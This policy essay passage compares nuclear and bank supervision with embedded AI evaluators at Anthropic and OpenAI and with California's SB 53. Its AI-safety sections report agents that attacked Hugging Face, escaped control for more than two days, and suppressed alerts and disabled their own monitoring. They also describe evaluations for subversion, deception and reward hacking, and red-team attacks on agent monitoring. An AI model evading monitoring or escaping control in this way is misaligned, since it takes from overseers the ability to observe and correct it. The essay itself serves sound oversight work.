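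In January 1996 the company's own reviewers called the internal programme ineffective and found that management tended to punish employees who raised concerns instead of rewarding them. Company studies had reached similar conclusions since 1991. The NRC's staff reviewed a ten-year period and found "repeated instances of discrimination", with the agency receiving an average of 42 allegations a year. Employees also believed that the managers responsible had not been properly disciplined.

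The NRC had already cited the company for violations and escalated its enforcement, which can include fines, but the company still handled concerns ineffectively. A Connecticut state nuclear advisory council criticised both the company and the NRC for failing to respond to employees promptly. Millstone's staff could contact a regulator with strong powers, but for years that did not solve the problem.

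The NRC's *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998) describes the technical reasons the reactors stopped. The company shut Unit 1 in November 1995 to refuel it. The NRC was investigating the reactor at the time and found possible violations in how the company refuelled it and cooled the spent fuel. The company shut Unit 2 in February 1996 because debris might have blocked valves in an emergency cooling system, and Unit 3 in March because other valves did not meet NRC requirements. In June the NRC moved all three to a watch-list category that requires a decision by the Commission, the agency's governing body, before a reactor can restart. Because the company had already shut the reactors, the NRC only had to withhold permission to restart them and never had to order a running reactor at Millstone to stop.

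### The 1996 order

On 24 October 1996 the NRC issued its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight*. Before any reactor restarted, the company had to write and begin carrying out a plan to handle employees' safety concerns and prevent retaliation. It also had to hire an outside organisation to oversee the plan. The NRC justified the order on safety grounds. Inspections were finding so many defects at the plant that it seemed some employees had been reluctant to report what they knew.

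The order made the outside organisation more independent than an ordinary consultant:

- The NRC had to approve the organisation and its oversight plan. None of its members could have had direct involvement in the activities they would oversee.
- Its staff had free access to the site once they had met the NRC's entry requirements. They could audit the handling of concerns, investigate alleged harassment and survey employees.
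- It reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least every quarter, so the company could not soften a report before the NRC saw it. The company had to respond to every recommendation.
- Employees who did not want to approach the company or the NRC could bring it a concern. It would pass the concern to the NRC and limit who else learned their names.
- The oversight would last until the NRC was satisfied that the company had corrected the original problems.

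In April 1997 the NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants for the job, subject to a final check of its financial independence. Northeast Utilities hired the consultants, but their contract barred them from any other work for the company until 12 months after the order ended. The NRC's *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1999) explains that this restriction was meant to stop them from writing flattering reports in the hope of future business.

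Little Harbor interviewed employees in the summer of 1997 and again in February 1998, and judged the company against 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. The NRC relied heavily on Little Harbor's findings but also did its own check of a sample of the company's work. In April 1998 Little Harbor found the company's performance acceptable for restart. On 15 June the Commission authorised Unit 3 to restart, and the unit did so in July, about 27 months after it had shut down. Unit 2 was still idle in early 1999, three years after it had stopped.

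The treatment of employees accounts for only part of the shutdown's length. A separate order required an independent check of the company's design corrections, and the company had a large backlog of other work. The length of the shutdown therefore shows how much leverage the NRC had, but not how much time protecting staff added.

The oversight did not end all retaliation either. In the summer of 1997, when Little Harbor was already at work, a new case of possible retaliation arose, involving employees in a programme for motor-operated valves. Little Harbor and the company reviewed it, and the NRC considered the remedies effective, though a formal enforcement case was still open in January 1999. By then the NRC was also receiving far fewer allegations. The fall more likely reflects real improvement than employees giving up, because surveys showed that they rated the company's programme highly.

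### From order to promise

Little Harbor said in November 1998 that it would support ending its role, and in January the NRC's staff recommended closing the order. The company wanted to keep Little Harbor for periodic reviews, so it needed to drop the 12-month ban on further work. The NRC's staff did not object, because they thought the consultants had been suitably critical. That may have been fair to Little Harbor, but the next overseer hired under a similar ban might reasonably expect the regulator to waive it.

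The Commission voted to lift the order in March 1999, with four commissioners approving and Chairman Jackson dissenting in part, according to NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999). Jackson cited continuing allegations, an upcoming reorganisation and the "fragility" of the new programmes, and wanted a modified order or a licence change to keep the outside audits mandatory. The majority accepted the company's own plan to continue them. Some of the protection therefore became a promise again, which a company can drop more easily than a licence condition, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Unlike Anthropic, however, Millstone's owner still had a regulator that planned further inspections and could issue another order.

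### Davis-Besse

In 2001, after another plant found cracks in the tubes that pass through its reactor's lid, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel anyway. The NRC drafted an order to shut down the reactor but never issued it, and the two sides agreed on a shutdown in mid-February. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, gives this account in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

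On 7 March FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the water, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The six-week delay left people near the plant exposed to this danger for longer, though it did not cause the corrosion, which had taken years.

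The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, reported on the delay in December 2002. According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, the Inspector General concluded that NRC staff had allowed it largely because they were concerned about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. In the finding, which an NRC reply reproduces, the Inspector General acknowledged that considering the cost was consistent with the agency's goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on plant owners. But the December deadline was meant to confirm that the reactors were sound. The staff could therefore give weight to FirstEnergy's costs without breaking any rule or taking a bribe, by following a goal the agency had set.

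The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the report as "seriously inaccurate and misleading." He argued in his response (NRC, 2003) that the shutdown order had become unnecessary, presumably because FirstEnergy had agreed to shut down earlier than it wanted. He thought it unfair to treat the draft order, which was prepared as a precaution, as evidence of wrongdoing. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says FirstEnergy resisted the order and the NRC set aside its own staff's concerns.

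GAO's findings make Meserve's defence harder to accept. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so it used guidance meant for licence changes. Its staff first decided that the plant did not meet several of the safety factors in that guidance, and it is unclear what changed their minds. The agency did not explain its decision in writing for more than a year. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of an accident and had not accounted for the uncertainty in its estimate. Even that estimate exceeded the level of risk that the NRC normally accepts. These findings do not prove that FirstEnergy's costs decided the matter, but GAO said it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable.

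Resident inspectors had also missed the danger. They knew that acid had built up on the lid and clogged air monitors, but they did not realise what this meant and did not fully report it to colleagues who might have understood. The NRC had rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

The NRC is now reducing inspections at all plants, partly because it considers their safety record good. The Commission approved the changes in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), and according to an NRC staff paper they cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that engineering inspections will fall from 280 hours a year to 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year. The inspection of how plants find and fix their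 own problems has produced more findings than any other, but it will become less frequent and use two people instead of four. The NRC is keeping two resident inspectors at each site and can restore inspections if safety declines, but it failed to notice the decline at Davis-Besse, partly because it was inspecting less.

### Why the same powers produced different results

The NRC could order a shutdown in both cases. At Millstone the reactors were already off, so the company had to show that it was ready to restart, and every month of delay cost it money. At Davis-Besse the reactor was running, so the NRC had to justify stopping it, on uncertain evidence and against an owner who said the plant was safe.

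Davis-Besse itself is the best evidence that this difference mattered. After FirstEnergy found the cavity, an NRC letter of 13 March 2002 made restart depend on the agency's approval (NRC, 2002). The NRC, which had earlier negotiated over six weeks of operation, then kept the reactor shut down for two years. The change in who needed permission was not the only cause, since the cavity had also made the danger undeniable. But because of that change, the NRC no longer had to prove its case to keep the reactor shut down.

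The two cases also differed in how the NRC made its decisions. For Millstone, it used a written restart procedure, regular public meetings and a Commission vote. Its decision to let Davis-Besse continue operating followed no suitable procedure and left little record. A regulator can give in to pressure to be lenient more easily when nobody will read its reasons.

Employees' complaints played a larger part at Millstone, where they had accumulated for years and the company's own studies supported them. At Davis-Besse, the NRC relied heavily on the owner's assurances and on inspectors who did not understand what they had seen. Outside inspectors are a poor substitute for employees who know the equipment and feel free to talk about it.

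### What an AI regulator would need

The NRC had leverage at Millstone because it could keep the reactors shut down. An AI regulator would have similar leverage only if the law required developers to get permission to release a model or to resume work after an incident, as some licensing proposals would. When OpenAI paused training in September, a regulator with the NRC's powers could have decided when it was safe to resume and required OpenAI to show that its safety staff could report problems without fear.

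An AI regulator might find it easier to assess how a company treats staff who raise concerns than to assess its models, because there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. Little Harbor interviewed employees, examined how the company had handled individual complaints and checked whether managers had acted on them, none of which required it to certify a reactor. An overseer could do the same at an AI company now, provided it could see confidential material and employees could legally talk to its staff.

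Long shutdowns would be harder to impose on an AI company, because its customers can often switch to a foreign model within days, while a Connecticut nuclear plant's customers cannot easily switch to a foreign reactor. The NRC took more than five months just to approve Millstone's overseer, and a frontier developer might release another model in that time. A regulator that worried about six weeks of costs to FirstEnergy would probably hesitate to stop a leading AI company for two years. It would be more likely to use a narrower power, such as holding back the next release or one kind of training while customers keep the models they already have.

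An AI regulator would also have to act before the company released a model for anyone to download. The NRC can keep a reactor shut down until the owner has fixed it, but a regulator could not do the same with a downloadable model, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

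## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 at the companies' invitation, unlike the NRC's inspectors, who work at nuclear plants whether or not the owners want them there. In his September essay, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit a team of these evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. They could support a safety team by giving their own view of a disputed test result and by listening when management will not. How much they help depends on what they may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish.

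### Anthropic's terms with METR

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR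 team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This makes talking to METR an ordinary part of the job, although an employer's encouragement is weaker than a legal right.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic decides whether a passage fits those categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the hidden text. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers published, so the final terms were probably better than METR might have feared.

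Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- The second tier provides more information and the right to publish without permission, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge in public.
- The third adds access like an employee's, and only METR has it.

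SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could legally keep an unwelcome review of that subject private, but says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing.

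### OpenAI's four agreements

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation has a specific task at OpenAI, whereas METR's remit at Anthropic covers the company's risks and safety practices in general.

Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to check: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether it would show in a model's reasoning. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded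 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of that work.

METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that OpenAI might buy is a poor choice to oversee it.

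| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, pledged as ongoing | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI must approve, for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages it | Pre-approved employees; others only after Apollo informs OpenAI | The announced terms mention no interviews |
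| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three evaluators can tell the public how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

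Under the strictest rule, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody was monitoring a model during a training run. To publish this, Apollo must find records that prove it or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the report, but it cannot repeat the engineer's statement.

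The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong or repeat rumours. But an engineer's knowledge is most valuable when the records are missing, and in those cases Apollo depends on OpenAI's cooperation.

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish those results. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete findings, and it also hears disputes about access and redactions that OpenAI's executives have not settled. OpenAI's directors therefore have the final say on internal deployment, which outsiders are least able to observe.

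### Findings published so far

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence of what deep access can produce. METR staff spent months studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast (about 1.3 to 3 times) as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only released models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. Data on internal models make that argument hard to defend.

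A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could raise this possibility more freely than an Anthropic employee because it would not face the consequences of declaring the threshold crossed.

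The finding may also be relevant to Anthropic's own rules. The company's conditional promises to delay apply to models that could compress two years of progress into one. METR's estimate is close to that threshold, although it uses different years for comparison. But METR can't order a delay, and Anthropic still decides what its policy requires.

Readers also have to take much of the analysis on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment it could redact any non-public information, which is far broader than the categories in the October announcement. Older terms may have applied, since METR had begun the work months before the announcement.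 METR was still able to state its main conclusions and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Investors face a similar problem with company accounts, because they cannot see the underlying records and must rely on an auditor's opinion. But financial auditors follow common rules, and AI evaluators have hardly any. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

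OpenAI's new agreements had produced less by the start of December. Transluce was due to begin only that month, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027. But an earlier exercise had already found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system, according to a 22 October report in METR's *Updates*. A METR employee had also found several in a similar test at Anthropic in March. Faults like these are easier to prove than a general judgement about risk, and the company has an interest in fixing them.

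### The September pledge and the White House Accord

OpenAI has not yet given any evaluator the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise."

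OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It has already agreed with Transluce to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027. Its programme is more than most developers had offered before, but it is not what Altman promised.

Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer, but it excludes model architecture, which could matter. An evaluator who can't see the architecture might not learn of a switch to the less readable designs that worried Balesni until the effects appeared in testing.

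The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets a weaker standard than Altman's pledge. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Anthropic says it committed to partnering with "independent external auditors or evaluators." ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

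Both companies can plausibly claim to have met that commitment within seven weeks, because neither description specifies how much the evaluators must see. When OpenAI announced its four agreements, it cited the Accord but did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz sees this as a sign that OpenAI may be retreating from the pledge, which is the more demanding of the two.

The Accord is also voluntary. NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force and that Trump called it "morally binding." A company that removed its evaluators would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine under the Accord. Still, the Accord commits six companies at once, and they may be more likely to keep a promise to admit evaluators than a promise to wait.

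### Who pays, and who can end the access

Unlike Boeing's certifying engineers, METR takes no pay from the companies it assesses. It relies on donations and received about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research. Transluce also takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and workspace.

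Donors can have interests too. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a claim by the Substack writer Kevin Bass that METR's funding ultimately depends on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has invested in Anthropic. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz says his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Even if Bass is right about the funding, that would not show that a donor had influenced METR's findings. METR's November report is weak evidence either way, since a finding that Anthropic's models greatly speed up research could both alarm the public and impress investors.

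Control over access is a more serious weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but the announced right to publish does not answer the objection. Anthropic could let an agreement lapse or give the next assessment to someone else, without having to dismiss METR in the middle of a scandal.

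The short OpenAI agreements make this a practical concern. Transluce will write its first report while it hopes for broader access in 2027. Little Harbor's contract at Millstone guarded against a similar temptation by banning follow-up work. Transluce is hoping for access rather than a fee, but access to unreleased models is itself valuable to an organisation that studies AI models. OpenAI's protocols do address conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

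Personal relationships may matter as much as money. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants. That reading is probably fair, but applying the rules strictly would leave few qualified evaluators, because the people who understand frontier models have mostly worked with one another.

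The field is small. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its funding. The shortage of evaluators gives METR some bargaining power, since a company that dropped it would have trouble finding an equally credible replacement. But METR now evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot at METR could affect the oversight of both.

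Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six evaluators will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with internal documents. He considers the arrangement a real step forward but wants more evaluators as the models become more capable. Expertise is another constraint. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference that an evaluator who tests only a model can miss the effect of the software around it, and that testing a complete agent is expensive.

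Employees could point the evaluators to the right documents, if they feel safe doing so. OpenAI's dismissal of METR's main contact, whatever the reason, has made that harder. Under the new rules, if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore know who the employee was from the start, even if the employee feared retaliation.

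Employees on the list know they are allowed to talk, which is one advantage over the informal contacts that preceded the dismissals. Boise State Public Radio also quotes OpenAI's assurance that evaluators can ask to speak to others. But OpenAI decides whom to approve, and the person who knows about a problem may be an engineer nobody thought to include.

### The bank examiner comparison

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. Both groups work alongside the staff and see how decisions develop, instead of reviewing a finished report. But bank examiners work for regulators, who can order changes, impose penalties and restrict a bank's business. The law also entitles examiners to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot send them away.

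Even these powers did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, in March 2023. The Federal Reserve reported in *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) that its supervisors had found weaknesses in the bank's governance, risk management and preparations for a sudden loss of deposits. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

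The supervisors were slow to act on what they knew. They noticed problems with how the bank managed the risk of rising interest rates in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding on this until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for that risk, but the bank failed before they did so. They also started work on an enforcement agreement in 2022 but never delivered it.

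The review gives several reasons. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable it had become. Congress and the Federal Reserve had also relaxed the rules for banks of its size. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, although no written policy required this. Michael Barr, who led the review, favoured stricter regulation, so his criticism of his predecessor's lighter approach calls for some caution. But the 31 findings and the undelivered agreement do not depend on his views on regulation.

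Silicon Valley Bank was not among the very largest US banks, where examiners have their most extensive permanent presence. A better source on those banks is *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), which David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor, wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the financial crisis. New York Fed staff told Beim in interviews that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, which made them less forceful in looking for problems and following them up. Many were also afraid to speak up inside the New York Fed, where the search for consensus could weaken a warning. One person said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

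Interviews can't measure how often deference changed a decision, but the mechanism is plausible because an examiner who needs information every day has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who supply it. METR's staff are in the same position, and Anthropic can also withdraw its cooperation altogether. The NRC tries to limit familiarity by moving its resident inspectors between plants, which would be hard for an organisation that cannot fill its existing posts.

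One advantage METR has over bank examiners is that it can publish a warning while there is still time to act on it, so customers, legislators and Anthropic's own employees can ask what the company intends to do. Banking law keeps most supervisory findings confidential, partly because publishing them could start a run, so Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did not know about the 31 open findings. Redactions weaken METR's advantage, as the November report showed, and management can more easily dismiss a warning when little of the evidence is visible.

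### Leicht's case for a permanent presence

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the US government to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside frontier developers. They would investigate incidents, and in normal times they would read internal messages, examine logs and ask to speak to executives. He wants them to watch the whole company instead of testing one model at a time, because a dangerous decision about training can come long before a release. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, arrived after the event and had only the access OpenAI chose to give them.

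Leicht prefers evaluators from private organisations to government officials, partly because the government lacks enough experts. Rival departments are also competing for control of AI policy, so expertise built in one could go to waste if another won. He also considers a permanent official presence inside private companies too intrusive. His argument most relevant to safety teams is that staff already know and trust the existing evaluators, whereas he expects a team's Slack channel would go quiet if officials from a national security agency joined it.

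The familiarity that encourages staff to talk to evaluators could also make evaluators reluctant to criticise the companies hosting them. Leicht acknowledges this as an open problem. He thinks it is worse while companies can choose whether to have evaluators, since an evaluator with a government mandate could be more adversarial. Beim's report suggests that a mandate would help less than Leicht hopes, because the New York Fed's supervisors had one and still deferred to the banks. But a mandate would at least prevent a company from ending an evaluator's access after an unfavourable report.

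Leicht would prefer a law, but he doubts that Congress will pass one in time. As a fallback, he proposes that the White House tell companies what it wants and phone them when something looks wrong. He expects the companies to comply because OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and Meta and xAI want good relations with the administration. The evaluators would have no power to stop a training run, but they would know which government officials to call.

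This would be quick to set up, and it would put a government behind the evaluators for the first time. But their position would depend on the interest of a president who has dismissed calls for guardrails. Leicht himself finds this concentration of power objectionable but considers it the best available trade-off. Safety researchers would also face a personal risk, because an evaluator might pass a warning to an official who does nothing, and a phone call from the White House would not give a researcher a legal claim to his or her job.

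Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A government that paid evaluators and guaranteed their access would remove two ways the company can influence them. The government would still have to decide what a developer must do when evaluators find that a model is too dangerous to use.

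## California: whistleblower law and the state's suit against OpenAI

Evaluators can work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only as long as the companies let them, but safety staff in California have some legal rights that their employers cannot withdraw. These rights come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws. In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two older laws over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

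Staff of the California Legislature described SB 53 as a "very light-touch" bill, much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they manage danger and protects some employees who report it, but it does not give any official the power to stop a training run or a release.

### Frameworks and incident reports

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

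SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reviews its safeguards before release or extensive internal use, and uses outside evaluators. But the company decides what to commit to on each of these topics. One framework could promise a week of testing and another six months, and both could be lawful. The law also does not require the company to give its safety team a minimum budget or a veto.

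The law does make a company's promises enforceable while they last, because a company that breaks its own framework now violates the law. The company can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause was presumably lawful, since it published both the new policy and its reasons. The rule may also encourage vague commitments, because a company that says it "may consider" a pause can hardly break that commitment. OpenAI chose to publish a separate framework for legal purposes, which may make it harder for the state to enforce promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

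A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It sends these confidential summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. They give the state some information about models the public cannot see, but the company writes them.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition is narrow, and it depends partly on what counts as a catastrophic risk. That is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons such as biological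 ones, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Four kinds of event then count as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
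- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have caused any deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses. On a plain reading of the law, OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell into the last category of reportable incident, which depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much the episode revealed about catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore lose control of hundreds of agents for more than two days without being clearly required to tell the state.

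A later disclosure fits the last category better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state would still have to show that the agents had used deception and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Safety staff would probably supply much of the evidence on both points.

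### A maximum fine of $1 million

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, which works out to about $1 million every eight minutes.

The gain from breaking the rules could be far larger. Suppose that keeping a promise in its framework would delay a release by a month and cost such a company 1 percent of that month's revenue, or about $54 million. If the attorney general caught one violation in ten, the expected penalty for breaking the promise would be at most $100,000, less than a five-hundredth of the gain.

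SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Penalties can add up, since the law does not specify how to count violations. A company preparing to sell shares may also fear an official finding of dishonesty more than the fine. But a company willing to accept bad publicity can treat the penalty as a minor expense.

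Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so enforcement depends entirely on that office. In February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated it with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The watchdog could publicise its argument but could not sue for the penalty itself.

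### Which employees SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee," meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition covers most of a safety team but probably excludes an engineer with other duties who notices a problem. The law protecting Boeing's delegated engineers has the same gap.

Other employees still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, including violations of SB 53. Covered employees are also protected if they report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. The Boeing engineer who questioned MCAS was told that there was no real violation, but under a rule like California's, that answer would not have removed the engineer's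 protection. The threshold is still high, because a researcher who thinks a week of testing is too short would need reasonable cause to connect the missing tests to a possible catastrophe.

The law protects covered employees who disclose concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not punish a covered employee for such a disclosure or prevent it by policy or contract, so a confidentiality agreement cannot stop a safety researcher from taking a qualifying concern to the attorney general.

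Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. A covered employee who uses it receives monthly updates on the company's investigation and response. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. OpenAI's directors would hear of a complaint about its executives without relying on those executives to pass it on. But the company runs the channel, and nothing requires the directors to act on the complaint or forward it to the state.

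An employee who suffers retaliation has several advantages in court. She must first show that her protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. She can also ask for a temporary court order, presumably including one that returns her to work. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would make other employees afraid to speak. If the order is granted, an appeal does not suspend it.

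Speed matters because a developer could release several models before a dismissal case ends. But the order would not prevent a company from dismissing someone for unrelated misconduct, so a dispute like OpenAI's with its three researchers would still depend on the company's real reason. SB 53's $1 million penalty does not apply to retaliation. The employee has to bring her own case under this part of the law, although she can recover reasonable attorney's fees if she wins.

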